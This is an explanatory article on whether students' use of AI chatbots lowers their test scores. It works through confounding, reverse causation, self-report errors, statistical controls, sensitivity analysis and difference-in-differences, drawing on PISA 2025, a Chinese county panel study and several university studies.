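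Even so, time pressure can distort the apparent effects of AI. It correlates at 0.24 with ChatGPT use and 0.37 with procrastination. Among students with the same level of ChatGPT use, one SD more time pressure goes with about 0.31 SD more procrastination. Multiplying 0.31 by 0.24, as in the rule for omitted traits, gives a bias of about 0.07. Adjusting for time pressure lowers the link between ChatGPT use and procrastination from 0.31 to 0.23, so time pressure alone accounts for about a quarter of it. This calculation assumes that time pressure came first, but some students are short of time because they procrastinate.

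Pressure does not always lead to more AI use. In the Chinese county, students in grades 9 and 12, the exam years, were less likely to have started using AI than other students. Strömberg and colleagues think these students were too busy preparing for the entrance exams. Pressure may increase AI use mainly when it comes from assignments, because a chatbot can write a student's overdue essay but can't take the exam.

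### When falling behind comes first

Low scores can also cause AI use, which researchers call reverse causation. Suppose a student is ill for two weeks and misses the start of algebra. She can't do the homework, so she asks a chatbot for the answers, and then she fails the next test. A survey that month would record a heavy user with a low score, although she would probably have failed even if she hadn't used the chatbot. Adjusting for her family or personality would not account for the illness, because neither changed when she fell ill.

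*How academic stress leads to artificial intelligence-generated design dependency*, a study of 492 Chinese design students, describes a chain from stress to procrastination, then to seeking help, and finally to dependence on AI. Abbas et al. instead describe procrastination as a result of using ChatGPT. Both studies rest on correlations, which fit either order, and both accounts can be true at once. *When cognitive offloading becomes dependence* describes a loop in which stressed students rely on AI, lose confidence in their own abilities and become more anxious.

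Asking students about AI use before asking about their results doesn't show which came first either. Abbas et al. asked students about ChatGPT use, then about two weeks later asked for their latest cumulative grade average. Most students had earned most of that average in earlier terms, so the ChatGPT use they reported could hardly have lowered it much unless they had been using ChatGPT the same way all along. Low grades may just as well have led to the ChatGPT use.

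Scores from before students started using AI are much better evidence. In the Chinese county, future users' monthly exam scores moved in parallel with non-users' scores until the month the users took up AI. If a gradual decline had driven students to AI, their scores would have started falling earlier.

A sudden setback, such as illness or loss of interest, could still lead a student to take up AI and lower her scores in the same month. Strömberg and colleagues doubt that this explains why users' exam scores later fell, by an average of 20% after six months. Among non-users, they found only five whose scores fell that far over six months. Very few students used AI in 2022 and 2023, so if setbacks often had such large effects, many more non-users' scores should have fallen that far. This is a good argument against large setbacks as the main explanation, but smaller ones are more common and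 could still account for a few percentage points of the fall.

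## What can comparing students by frequency of use show?

A frequency gradient, the pattern of average scores across groups that report different amounts of AI use, does not by itself show that using AI more lowers scores. For example, non-users might score highest, monthly users a little lower, weekly users lower again and daily users lowest. This can look much like a dose-response relationship in medicine, where a drug's side effects get worse with each larger dose and doctors take this as a sign that the drug causes them.

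This reasoning works in a drug trial because researchers decide who gets which dose, usually at random, but students choose how much they use AI. If a trait associated with low scores is more common among heavier users, average scores will fall as use rises even if chatbots have no effect.

### A slope without an effect

Suppose that organised students average 520 points on a test, disorganised students average 460, and AI changes nobody's score. Suppose also that disorganised students tend to use chatbots more often.

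| AI use | Organised students | Disorganised students | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 20% | 508 |
| Monthly | 65% | 35% | 499 |
| Weekly | 50% | 50% | 490 |
| Daily | 35% | 65% | 481 |

In this example, scores fall by nine points with each step up in frequency of use, so daily users score 27 points lower than non-users. That is almost the same as the gap for drafting in PISA 2025, but here taking the chatbots away would not raise any student's score.

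A steady slope rules out some confounders. If the only difference between students were that some had no internet at home, non-users would score differently from users, but weekly and daily users would score the same. A confounder can produce a slope only if it keeps changing from one group to the next, as disorganisation and time pressure easily could.

Confounding can also hide a real effect. If the shares in the table were reversed, so that 35% of non-users and 80% of daily users were organised, and each step up in use lowered a student's score by nine points, all four groups would average 481. A researcher would see no difference between the groups, even though daily use lowered each student's score by 27 points.

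### Why moderate users often do best

In the PISA 2025 results described earlier, moderate users of AI for research or summarising outscored both rare and daily users. Researchers call this pattern an inverted U. With AI, it appears only if they leave out non-users, who score highest of all.

The same pattern appears with older technologies. *The Relationship Between Internet Use, Achievement, and Persistence in Digital Tasks* found that moderate internet users answered more accurately than both heavy users and students who rarely or never went online. The study covered 153,603 students in 27 countries who took PISA in 2018. The pattern also appears in the 2025 figures on digital devices for learning at school, where moderate use means up to five hours a day. The OECD suggests that moderate use of AI may help students too.

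Occasional use may be better for learning than heavy use. A student who asks a chatbot to explain two hard problems a week gets unstuck and still does most of the work, but one who asks about every problem may do too little of the work to learn much from it.

But moderate users may already be better organised. The OECD's figures on leisure support this explanation. Students who use devices for fun at school for up to an hour a day score higher in science than those who never do, even after adjustment for family background. This is probably because students who keep their leisure to an hour are good at managing their time, since games and messages are unlikely to teach them science. They may also be the ones who use chatbots in moderation.

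Non-users' scores are harder to interpret because they depend on why these students don't use AI. Some are strong students who choose not to use it, and others can't get it. Suppose again that AI has no effect, that users average 490, that students who abstain by choice average 530, and that students without access average 450. If 60% of non-users abstain by choice, non-users average 498, which is higher than the average for users. If only 40% do, they average 482, which is lower.

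This could explain why non-users do well in the AI figures but badly in the figures on devices for learning. Most students in rich countries who avoid chatbots could use them. The 17% who don't use devices for learning at school may have no choice, and the OECD suggests that equipment shortages may partly explain their low scores. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether non-users' scores are unusually spread out, as they should be if the group combines very strong and very weak students.

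### What students report and what they do

Most research on students' chatbot use relies on small samples and self-reports, according to *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026). These reports are often wrong, and the errors are larger for some uses than for others.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) compared students' reports of their AI use with their chat logs. In an experiment with 211 Middlebury undergraduates, they gave some students a logged-in ChatGPT account to use while studying a new topic and writing an essay. About a week later, they asked the students what they had used AI for. The logs showed that 29% of the students with access had used it to draft text, but only 17% reported doing so. For editing, the figures were 23% and 14%. The gap was proportionally smaller for explaining concepts, at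 56% and 46%.

Some students had probably forgotten, and the language model that sorted the logs may have misclassified some requests. But these students had permission to use AI, so they had less reason to hide it than students who break a rule. If students elsewhere also underreport drafting more than other uses, surveys are least accurate about the use that worries teachers most.

Shame may also lead students to underreport their AI use. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas surveyed 338 university students for *Underreporting of AI use* after noticing that surveys of the same setting could differ by up to 40 percentage points. About 60% of the students said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* In a follow-up survey, students attributed the gap to shame and the fear of seeming unable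 to do the work. Students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI, as the broadcaster KQED points out. Both errors are probably present, and the true figure could lie anywhere between the two estimates. Contractor and Reyes likewise warn that students in their own earlier survey may have left out uses they considered inappropriate.

People also misjudge what they use chatbots for even when they have no coursework to hide. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people described their chatbot use and then donated their chat histories. Asking the chatbot to make a decision ranked third among the uses they reported but first in the histories. Using it to deliberate ranked second in the reports but second to last in the histories. These reports weren't about schoolwork, but a student could similarly remember using a chatbot to study when she mostly asked it for answers.

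Even when students accurately report how often they use AI, their answers can be a poor measure of how much they use it. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) used a five-point frequency scale, and acknowledges that it can't distinguish one long, sophisticated session from several short, shallow ones. PISA's scale has the same weakness. Suppose that each weekly hour of AI use lowers a student's score by 10 points. A student who uses a chatbot for five minutes every day loses about 6 points, while one who uses it for four hours every Sunday loses 40. PISA would record the first as a daily user and the second as a weekly user, so weekly use would look more harmful than daily use.

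### How wrong answers bend a gradient

How reporting errors affect a gradient depends on which students make them. Suppose that average scores really fall by 10 points with each step up in use, and that the four groups are the same size.

| Students' answers | Never | Monthly | Weekly | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 510 | 500 | 490 | 480 |
| 40% of students answer at random | 504 | 498 | 492 | 486 |
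| 40% of daily users answer "never" | 501 | 500 | 490 | 480 |

Random answers mix the groups, which shrinks the gap between non-users and daily users from 30 points to 18. A researcher would underestimate the difference but still see a straight line.

Students who hide heavy use distort the relationship between reported use and scores. If 40% of daily users answer "never" out of embarrassment, their lower scores pull down the average for reported non-users, and monthly users seem to score almost as well as non-users. A researcher could mistake this effect for evidence that monthly use is safe and that scores start to fall only with weekly use.

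Students who answer carelessly can make AI use appear related to test scores when it isn't. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 students, 950 answer carefully and average 500 points however often they use AI. Of these, 300 never use it and 150 use it daily. The other 50 rush through everything, average 400 on the test and tick "daily" without reading the question. Daily users now average 475, 25 points below non-users, because of 5% of the students. If half of the careless students tick "never" instead, non-users average 492, monthly and weekly users 500, and daily users 486, which forms an inverted U.

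Careless students do tend to score lower on PISA. The OECD's *Developing measures of engagement in PISA*, which uses data from the 2012, 2015 and 2018 rounds, consistently links disengagement to worse test results. Boys, poorer students and students from immigrant backgrounds are more likely to be disengaged. But the various measures of disengagement mostly don't agree, so researchers can't simply identify the careless students and remove them. Nobody has shown how much of the AI gradient these students account for. The example's 100-point deficit is also a strong assumption. If the careless students scored only 50 points lower, the gap would be half as large.

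### The precedent of computers

Researchers faced the same problem with computers a generation ago. In *Computers and Student Learning*, Fuchs and Woessmann (2004) studied the maths scores of 96,855 students in 31 countries who took PISA in 2000. Students with one computer at home scored 22.7 points higher than students with none, and students with several scored 29.5 points higher. Scores rose with the number of computers, which looked like evidence that computers helped students learn.

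Fuchs and Woessmann then adjusted for more and more of the students' circumstances. Each row of the table includes the adjustments from the rows above it.

| Adjustment added | One computer | Several computers |
|---|---|---|
| None | +22.7 | +29.5 |
| Gender, age and school grade | +17.1 | +21.7 |
| Family background | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| School resources | −2.1 | −6.6 |
| School rules and management, classmates' backgrounds, and country | −5.9 | −13.9 |

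Most of the advantage disappeared once Fuchs and Woessmann compared students with similar families, because in 2000 richer and better-educated parents were more likely to own computers. After all the adjustments, students with more computers scored lower than those with fewer. Fuchs and Woessmann suggest that students mostly used home computers to play games. They also caution that even the last row may not show the effect of computers, because the groups may still differ in unobserved traits.

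The gap for AI is unlikely to reverse in the same way, because AI use is less closely tied to family income. A home computer was expensive in 2000, while a basic chatbot is free to anyone with a phone. But the computer figures are a good reason not to trust a steady trend across levels of use, since theirs ran in the wrong direction despite a very large sample.

After all the adjustments, Fuchs and Woessmann also found an inverted U for computer use at school. Compared with students who used computers there between a few times a year and several times a month, those who never used them scored about 2 points lower in maths, and those who used them several times a week scored about 6 points lower. The adjusted differences for internet use at school were about 2 and 9 points.

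They offer two explanations. The first is that teachers may have avoided using computers with the weakest students, which would explain the low scores of non-users, while frequent use itself lowered scores. The second is that a little computer use may help and a lot may hurt, in which case the best amount was less than several times a week. The scores fit both explanations equally well, but the choice between them matters a lot to a school that uses no computers, because under the first, buying some would not raise its students' scores.

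*Virtually No Effect?* (Falck, Mang and Woessmann, 2015), a later study, improved on this by comparing each student's scores in two subjects. It used data on 155,948 eighth-graders in 30 countries from TIMSS, an international test of maths and science. Teachers reported how often their classes used computers in each subject, and almost half of the students used them more in one subject than in the other. If computers help, a student who uses them in science but not in maths should do better in science than her maths score suggests. Her family, general ability and motivation are the same in both subjects, so they can't explain the difference.

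In a comparison between students, those who used computers more had higher scores. Falck and colleagues found that this advantage shrank to about zero when they compared results within the same student. That average combined two opposite effects in science. Compared with no use, daily use of computers to look up information raised scores by 0.10 to 0.13 SD, while daily use to practise skills lowered them by 0.07 to 0.11 SD. The comparison between students had instead suggested that data analysis was the useful activity.

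This method has limits too. A teacher who likes computers may also be a better science teacher, although adjusting for teachers' backgrounds and methods changed the results little. Among fourth-graders who had the same teacher for both subjects, Falck and colleagues again found opposite effects, this time in maths. Researchers can't repeat the comparison with the AI answers from PISA 2025, because the OECD asked about schoolwork in general, not about each subject. Asking how often students use AI for maths and for science separately would be a simple improvement to the next round.

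### Why comparisons between countries say little about students

Countries where students use AI more tend to have lower average scores. This does not show that AI users score lower than their classmates, because a pattern among groups may not hold for the individuals in them. Assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy.

Suppose that in country A, 20% of students use AI, and that users average 520 and non-users 510. In country B, 80% use it, and users average 460 and non-users 450. Users are 10 points ahead in both countries. But country A averages 512 and country B 458, so the country with more AI use is 54 points behind.

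In PISA 2025, for example, countries with more school computers per student have higher science scores. The correlation is 0.60 across all participating countries and economies, and 0.37 after accounting for national income. Yet within the average OECD country, students in schools with more computers score no higher than other students. The number of computers therefore does not seem to be the reason well-equipped countries do better.

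Comparing a few selected countries is even less informative, because the result depends on which ones are chosen. *ChinaTechNews' China's PISA toppers use less AI. Singapore students uses more* (2026) contrasts the two highest scorers in science. In the four Chinese areas that took part, 41% of students use AI at least weekly to help them learn, and the average science score is 597. In Singapore, 66% do, and the average is 560. That comparison would suggest that AI lowers scores, but comparing Singapore with the average OECD country would suggest the opposite, because only 46% of students there use AI that often and the average score is 78 points lower. The article cautions that neither case shows an effect of AI.

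### What a gradient is good for

Comparing students by frequency of use can rule out some large effects if the researcher assumes a limit on how much the groups' scores would have differed without AI. That difference is the selection bias, and the causal effect equals the observed gap minus it. Students who draft with AI daily score 28 points lower than non-users. If their scores without AI would have been within 20 points of the non-users' scores, in either direction, then the effect lies between −48 and −8 points. That would rule out both no effect and a loss of more than 48 points. But if the groups could have differed by 30 points, the effect could be anywhere from −58 to +2 points, so even its direction is uncertain.

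The same reasoning is more reassuring about weekly use of AI "to help me learn", where users and non-users score about the same. If such use lowered scores by 50 points, weekly users would have to be students who would otherwise have scored 50 points higher than non-users. That is half a standard deviation, and because the OECD has already adjusted for family background, the whole advantage would have to come from other traits. A loss of 5 or 10 points is much harder to rule out.

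If we assume only that heavier users would have scored no higher than lighter users without AI, then daily drafting lowers scores by at most 28 points on average. That assumption could be wrong, because daily users report more curiosity and frequent users come from better-off families.

Gradients also help researchers decide what to study next. The low scores of students who summarise texts with AI only once or twice a year still need an explanation, but the drop in scores between weekly and daily users is a better place to look for harm. To test for harm, researchers need to follow students who move from weekly to daily use and see whether their scores fall afterwards. Strömberg and colleagues did something similar in China and found larger losses among heavier users.

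## How far can statistical controls remove selection bias?

Statistical controls compare AI users with non-users who share the same measured traits, so they remove only the selection bias that comes from those traits. Most studies of chatbots don't measure motivation or time pressure, and many also don't measure how well students were doing before they started using AI. Studies that use these controls also disagree. AI users scored lower on a German accounting exam and got higher grades at an online university, while an economics class showed no clear difference. Different kinds of students chose to use AI in each place, which could explain much of the disagreement.

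### How regression and matching work

Suppose that 100 students use a chatbot and 100 don't, and that all 200 took a test the year before, when none of them used a chatbot.

| Last year's result | Users | Non-users | Users' average now | Non-users' average now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70 | 30 | 440 | 450 |
| Strong | 30 | 70 | 540 | 550 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 470 | 520 |

Users score 50 points below non-users overall, but only 10 points below non-users who had the same result last year. The other 40 points are there because most users were already weak students.

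In regression adjustment, a researcher writes down a formula such as

score = a + b × AI + c × strong + everything else

where AI is 1 for users, as before, and "strong" is 1 for students who did well last year. A computer then finds the values of a, b and c that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Here they are 450, −10 and 100, so the adjusted gap, b, is −10 points. Each further control, such as gender or parents' education, adds one more term to the formula.

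In propensity-score matching, the researcher first estimates each student's probability of using AI from the measured traits. This probability, the propensity score, is 70% for weak students and 30% for strong ones here. The researcher then pairs each user with a non-user who has a similar score, reusing some non-users if there aren't enough. Matching on one score is much easier than finding two students who are alike on twenty separate traits. If the paired groups have the same measured traits on average, the researcher compares their test results, and the difference is again −10 points.

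Matching and regression can give different answers when AI affects some students more than others. If AI lowered weak students' scores by 20 points and didn't affect strong students' scores, matching would give an average loss of 14 points, because 70% of users are weak students. Regression would give 10, because in this example it weights the two groups equally. Matching fails when there are too few non-users to match with users, as there would be in Vietnam.

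Controls also need to account for timing, because a student who gets help in week eight can't have dropped out in week three. If the comparison group includes early dropouts, the help will look effective even if it did nothing, a problem called immortal time bias. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025), an evaluation of a university programme that used a predictive model to guide student support, addressed this by matching 1,859 supported students to others with similar predicted chances of success at the same point in time.

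Both methods assume that no unmeasured confounder remains. Among students with the same measured traits, AI users must be students who would have scored the same on average as non-users if they hadn't used AI. If the weak users in the example also skip more lessons than the weak non-users, part of the remaining 10 points is still selection bias. As Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) point out in *Making sense of sensitivity*, researchers can't verify this assumption from their data. They can only check that the groups are alike in the traits they measured.

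### Why an earlier test score is the best control

A student's score from before she used AI already reflects her ability, her family, her past teachers and how hard she usually works. A researcher who has that score doesn't need to measure each one separately. Oster (2016) uses the same reasoning about pay in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*. She argues that education and family background shouldn't explain more of a person's wage than an earlier wage does, because both contributed to the earlier wage.

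PISA has no earlier scores for its students, and adjusting for family background only reduces the standard deviation of science scores from about 100 points to 94. If the OECD had a score from two years earlier that had a correlation of 0.8 with the 2025 score, the standard deviation among students with the same earlier score would be only 60 points. For a 28-point gap to appear without any effect of AI, daily users would have to be about 0.3 standard deviations weaker than non-users with the same family background, or nearly 0.5 weaker than non-users with the same earlier score. Adjusting for an earlier score would therefore make it harder for hidden differences to explain the gap, and would also directly remove the biggest such difference, prior achievement.

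Earlier scores measure ability imperfectly because students have good and bad days. If users were really 20 points weaker than non-users, and 15% of the variation in earlier scores within each group was luck, adjusting for those scores would still leave about 3 points of bias. An earlier score also can't reflect later events, such as an illness or a new job.

Without earlier scores, even a finding of no difference is hard to interpret. At the University of Massachusetts, two professors banned AI in the morning section of a course and allowed it, with guidance, in the afternoon section. They found no major differences in exam results or final grades, according to Athol Daily News' *Use of AI in the classroom doesn't lead to higher grades* (2025). But they had given AI to the afternoon section because afternoon students had usually done slightly worse. Similar results could mean that AI helped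 a little, or that that year's afternoon students were better than usual.

### When controls make the estimate worse

Controlling for something that AI use changes can hide all of the harm. Suppose that using a chatbot cuts a student's study time by two hours a week, that each weekly hour of study adds 5 points to the student's score, and that AI has no other effect. Using AI would lower the score by 10 points. But a researcher who compared users with non-users who study for the same number of hours would find no loss.

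The estimate can even have the wrong sign. A user who studies five hours a week would have studied seven without the chatbot, so she is more diligent than a non-user who studies five. Suppose diligent students also pay more attention in class, which raises their scores by 3 points for each hour they would study without the chatbot. Users then score 6 points higher than non-users with the same study time, and AI appears to help even though it lowers scores by 10 points. If users and non-users were equally diligent to begin with, the raw gap would have been right.

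Adding controls indiscriminately can therefore create or amplify bias, as Cinelli and Hazlett also warn. Controlling for study hours, attendance, confidence or homework marks from the same term is risky because each could be partly a result of using AI. Gender, parents' education and test scores from before chatbots don't carry this risk.

### Lower exam scores in an accounting course

*Generative AI Usage and Exam Performance* (Wecks, Voshaar and colleagues, 2024) studied an introductory accounting course at a German university in the winter of 2023–24. Students could not use AI in the exam, but they wrote case-study essays during the term. The researchers ran these essays through ZeroGPT, which estimates how much of a text AI has written, and counted students as AI users if the estimate was above 50%. By this measure, 59 of the 193 students in the sample were users.

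Users scored 9.0 points lower than non-users on the 100-point exam. The researchers adjusted for school-leaving grades, the number of times students had taken the exam, tutorial attendance, vocational training, voluntary service, gender, field of study and whether students had a LinkedIn profile. This reduced the gap by about a quarter, to 6.7 points (0.3 standard deviations), with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to roughly 13 points. When the researchers instead reweighted the non-users to match the users on the same traits, the gap was 6.5 points.

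School-leaving grades are a good control, since students earned them before the course. Attendance is a doubtful one. Students who have AI write their essays have less need to go to tutorials, and if they skip them for that reason, adjusting for attendance hides some of the harm. But if losing interest leads students both to skip tutorials and to use AI, leaving attendance out would exaggerate the harm. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need attendance figures from before students started using AI.

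The sample may also make AI users look worse. Of the 572 students who answered the initial survey, the researchers excluded the 243 who never handed in an essay. Students who handed one in without AI had to do the work themselves, but the AI users may include some who would have handed in nothing if a chatbot hadn't made it easy. If so, the study compares hard-working non-users with a more mixed group of users.

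The detector may also have flagged the wrong students. In an anonymous survey, 9 of 30 students said they had used AI for the essay, which is close to the detector's 31% but supports only the overall share. The real gap is probably larger than the measured one if the detector's mistakes are random, but smaller if it tends to flag the formulaic prose of weak writers. A second detector, designed for German, gave an adjusted gap of 8.5 points.

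Wecks and colleagues conclude that they have measured an effect of AI and not just an association, partly because a statistical check, the RESET test, showed no sign of omitted variables. But that test mainly detects curved relationships missing from the formula. It can't detect an omitted trait such as motivation if that trait simply raises scores.

Among students with above-median school grades, users scored 12.3 points lower than non-users. Among the rest, users scored 2.1 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers argue that able students have more to lose by skipping the work. Another possibility is that an able student who hands in an AI-written essay has already given up on the course, while a weaker student may just need help with the writing.

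Among 27 students who had failed the exam the year before, when ChatGPT was barely available, those who went on to use AI improved less than those who didn't. However, the future AI users had done better on the failed exam, and both groups did equally well the second time. Students with especially bad results tend to improve most anyway, so this small comparison adds little evidence.

### Higher grades among volunteers

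At Los Angeles Pacific University, an online university mostly for working adults, students who chose to use an AI course assistant got higher grades. George Hanshaw, Ethan Wicker and Kristen Denlinger studied 1,340 students in 99 courses, for a total of 2,094 student-course pairs. Users averaged 3.28 grade points and non-users 3.05, according to *Landmark Study Shows Significant Impact of AI Course Assistants on Student Success* (Ghai, 2024), an article from Nectir, which supplies the assistant. The difference is about 0.2 standard deviations, in the opposite direction from the German result.

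Hanshaw and colleagues used propensity-score matching, but Nectir names only age, gender and ethnicity as controls. None of these measures a student's earlier performance. Hanshaw and colleagues call the study experimental in their published paper, but *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) points out in its review of the research that students chose whether to use the assistant.

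*How Los Angeles Pacific University Increased Student GPA by 7.5% (Peer-Reviewed Study)* (Ghai, 2025) counts students as users if they turned to the assistant at least three times. This probably selected students who were still working on the course, since someone who stopped logging in after two weeks had little chance to reach three uses and probably failed. If the two groups were otherwise identical, but an extra 7% of non-users got a zero because they had stopped taking part, non-users would average 3.05, which was their actual average. Nectir adds that some students did not use the assistant because they had trouble with access or were uncomfortable with new tools, which could also have held them back in an online course.

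The results are also course grades, not scores on an unaided test. Chirikov (2026) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* that grades become less informative when AI can do the graded work. The university reduced this problem by setting up its assistant to ask guiding questions instead of completing assignments. But students who were comfortable with the assistant may also have been more likely to use ChatGPT, which can complete assignments.

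### No clear difference in an economics class

*AI-Enhanced Test Preparation and Student Performance* (Milovanska-Farrington and Tomberlin, 2026) includes results from before the AI use, which the Los Angeles study apparently lacked. It covers 95 students in three sections of an introductory economics class in spring 2025. All the students had the same instructor and took the same three exams. Before the third exam, students in one section had to use ChatGPT to write practice questions with solutions, solve some of the questions themselves and compare their answers with ChatGPT's. In another section, the task was optional and earned extra credit, which the researchers left out of the exam scores. The remaining section had no such task.

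In the optional section, 14 students did the task and 20 did not.

| Exam | Did the AI task | Did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.1% | 80.5% | −1.4 |
| 2 | 77.7% | 80.6% | −2.9 |
| 3 (after the task) | 70.4% | 72.0% | −1.6 |

The volunteers scored slightly lower than the other students on the third exam, but they had trailed by about as much on both earlier exams. A researcher who saw only the third exam might have attributed the gap to the task. Milovanska-Farrington and Tomberlin suggest that the extra credit appealed most to students who needed the points. Voluntary AI use attracted slightly weaker students in this study, unlike in Los Angeles, where it probably attracted more engaged ones.

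The comparison between sections avoids this problem because students in the required section could not choose whether to do the task. Their scores fell by 7.3 percentage points between the second and third exams, compared with 6.0 in the section without the task, a difference of −1.3 points. Measured from the first exam, the difference is −5.9 points. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the sample is so small that the results are also compatible with a loss of 10 points. The researchers dropped two students who did not do the required task, which could make that section look slightly better. The task was also a single guided exercise, which is very different from having a chatbot draft essays every day.

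### Using measured traits to guess at unmeasured ones

An estimate that barely changes when researchers add controls can still be badly biased, though researchers often conclude from such stability that selection bias is small. Oster gives an example in which education has no effect on wages, but two parts of ability are related to both education and wages. If the researcher can measure only the part that varies little between people, controlling for it hardly changes the estimate, even though the entire apparent effect of education is bias.

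Oster therefore also considers R-squared, the share of the variation in scores that a formula accounts for. Her approximation for the effect after removing all the bias is

β* ≈ β̃ − δ(β° − β̃)(Rmax − R̃)/(R̃ − R°)

The symbols mean:

- β° is the gap before adding controls, and R° is the R-squared of that comparison.
- β̃ is the gap after adding controls, and R̃ is the R-squared with them.
- Rmax is the R-squared the researcher would get by adding every confounder, including the unmeasured ones.
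- δ is how strongly the unmeasured traits are related to AI use, relative to the measured ones. At δ = 1, they are equally related.
- β* is the estimated causal effect.

Nobody knows δ or Rmax. Oster suggests δ = 1 as an upper limit, because researchers usually measure the most important traits first. She suggests setting Rmax to 1.3 times R̃, a value at which at least 90% of the results in a sample of randomised studies would have survived the adjustment. She also tested the general approach on five links between mothers' behaviour or babies' health and later outcomes, using values of Rmax based on siblings. Only the two links supported by outside evidence survived.

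PISA's 28-point gap for daily drafting is already adjusted for family background, so β̃ = −28. If AI use alone accounts for 1% of the variation in scores, and AI use and family background together account for 13%, then Rmax is 0.169 under Oster's rule, and the fraction in the formula is (0.169 − 0.13)/(0.13 − 0.01), or 0.325. The table uses these values and δ = 1 to give β* for two possible raw gaps.

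| Raw gap (β°) | Adjusted gap (β̃) | β* if Rmax = 0.169 | β* if Rmax = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −31 | −28 | −27 | −14 |
| −25 | −28 | −29 | −42 |

The estimate hardly changes under the 1.3 rule, but that rule is too lenient for PISA because the controls explain so little of the variation. An earlier test score would explain much more, so an Rmax of 0.70 is more realistic. With that value, the effect could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 times the adjusted gap.

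### When the adjustment widens the gap

The bottom row of the table is more likely to apply to PISA, because frequent AI users tend to be better off. If controlling for family background reveals more harm, Oster's formula assumes that controlling for unmeasured traits would reveal still more, so it estimates that AI lowers scores by 42 points instead of 28.

This conclusion depends on the sign of δ. Oster assumes that δ is positive, meaning that unmeasured traits bias the gap in the same direction as measured ones. Under this assumption, if AI users have richer parents, their unmeasured traits must also, on the whole, favor higher scores.

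But AI users could easily be both richer and less motivated. Suppose one standard deviation of motivation is worth 40 points among students with the same family background, and daily drafters are 0.35 standard deviations less motivated. By the rule for omitted traits, lower motivation then accounts for 14 points of their gap, and AI for only the other 14. This corresponds to δ = −1 in Oster's formula. If δ were about −2, AI would have no effect. PISA's data on scores and family background would be the same in every case, so we can't use them to determine which value is right.

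Oster tested how often δ is negative, using American data on education and wages. She left out different combinations of controls and found a negative δ in only 2 of 211 cases. But her controls were traits that tend to go together, such as parents' education, parents' occupations, race and region, while wealth and diligence may not.

### How strong would a hidden trait have to be?

Cinelli and Hazlett avoid guessing at δ. They instead calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to remove the estimated effect. Their robustness value is

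RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |t|/√df

Here, t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of students minus the number of values the researcher estimated. RV is a share of the variation that the measured traits leave unexplained. A confounder would bring the estimate to zero if it explained this share of the remaining variation in both AI use and scores, but not if it explained less of both.

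In the German accounting course, t is −2.17 and df is about 180, so f is 0.16 and RV is about 15%. School-leaving grades explain about 11% of the variation in exam scores that the other variables leave over. To account for the whole estimate of 6.7 points, a hidden trait would therefore have to predict exam scores better than school grades do and also be closely related to AI use. If its link with one were weaker, its link with the other would have to be stronger. That is reassuring about the size of the estimate, but much less so about its statistical significance, which would disappear if a hidden trait explained between 1% and 2% of the leftover variation in both AI use and exam scores.

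Suppose that daily drafting explains 1% of the variation in PISA science scores that remains after controlling for family background. Then f is 0.10 and RV is just under 10%, which is the share of the remaining variation in both AI use and scores that a confounder equally related to each would need to explain to account for the whole gap. Prior achievement is very closely related to scores, so a weaker relationship with AI use would be enough. If it explained 60% of the remaining variation in scores, it would need to explain only 1.7% of the remaining variation in AI use, which is a correlation of about −0.13.

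A correlation of that size is quite possible. At Middlebury College, the correlation between having above-median grades and using AI at least a few times a month was about −0.15. In the Chinese county, however, the students who took up AI had started out slightly ahead.

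## What happens to exam scores after students start using AI?

In the Chinese county described earlier, monthly exam scores fell by about 20% within six months of students starting to use AI, compared with students who never used it. Strömberg and colleagues followed the same students over time, so lasting traits such as ability or family background can't explain the fall, but something else that changed at about the time a student took up AI could. This is much better evidence of harm than a single survey comparing users with non-users. But the effect is so large, and the records so regular, that other researchers need to check its size.

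### Thirty months of exams and homework

The local education bureau supplied exam results from nine schools from September 2022 to June 2025. Every month, students took closed-book exams in seven subjects in lower secondary school and up to nine in upper secondary. The records came only from each student's current school, so the 8,466 students in grades 9 and 12 had three years of results and the others had one or two.

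The bureau also supplied homework scores for 18,345 students. Students downloaded weekend assignments from a digital platform and submitted answers there, so the researchers could calculate how long each assignment took.

In the June 2025 survey, students reported when they had started using AI. Teachers sent the survey link through class chat groups and told students to look up when they had registered with each AI app. Few students used AI before 2024. Use rose quickly from September 2024 and again from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models.

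Strömberg and colleagues put all scores on a scale where 100 is the average for students who had not yet started using AI. A fall of 20% is therefore 20 points on this scale, or 14 marks on an exam with an average mark of 70.

### Difference-in-differences with four numbers

Difference-in-differences compares the change in one group's scores with the change in another's. Suppose these are the average scores of students who start using AI in January and of students who never do.

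| | December | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started using AI in January | 102 | 84 | −18 |
| Never used AI | 98 | 95 | −3 |

In June, users scored 11 points lower than non-users. That gap understates the loss, because users were 4 points ahead in December. The 18-point fall in users' scores overstates it, since non-users' scores also fell by 3 points, perhaps because the June exam was harder. Subtracting the non-users' change from the users' change gives −18 − (−3) = −15 points.

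This is the effect of AI only if the users would also have lost 3 points without AI. The parallel-trends assumption is that, without AI, both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount, even if one group scored higher than the other. If many of the users took up AI because they were ill, and users would have lost an average of 8 points anyway, the effect of AI is only −10 points.

In the county, students started using AI in many different months, which researchers call staggered adoption. Strömberg and colleagues used a method by the economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna that repeats the calculation for each starting month. For students who started in month g, the effect in a later month t is

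effect(g, t) = average of (Yt − Yg−1) for students who started in month g − average of (Yt − Yg−1) for students who never used AI

Here Yt is a student's score in month t, and Yg−1 is the score in the last month before the student started using AI. The researchers then average these effects over all the starting months.

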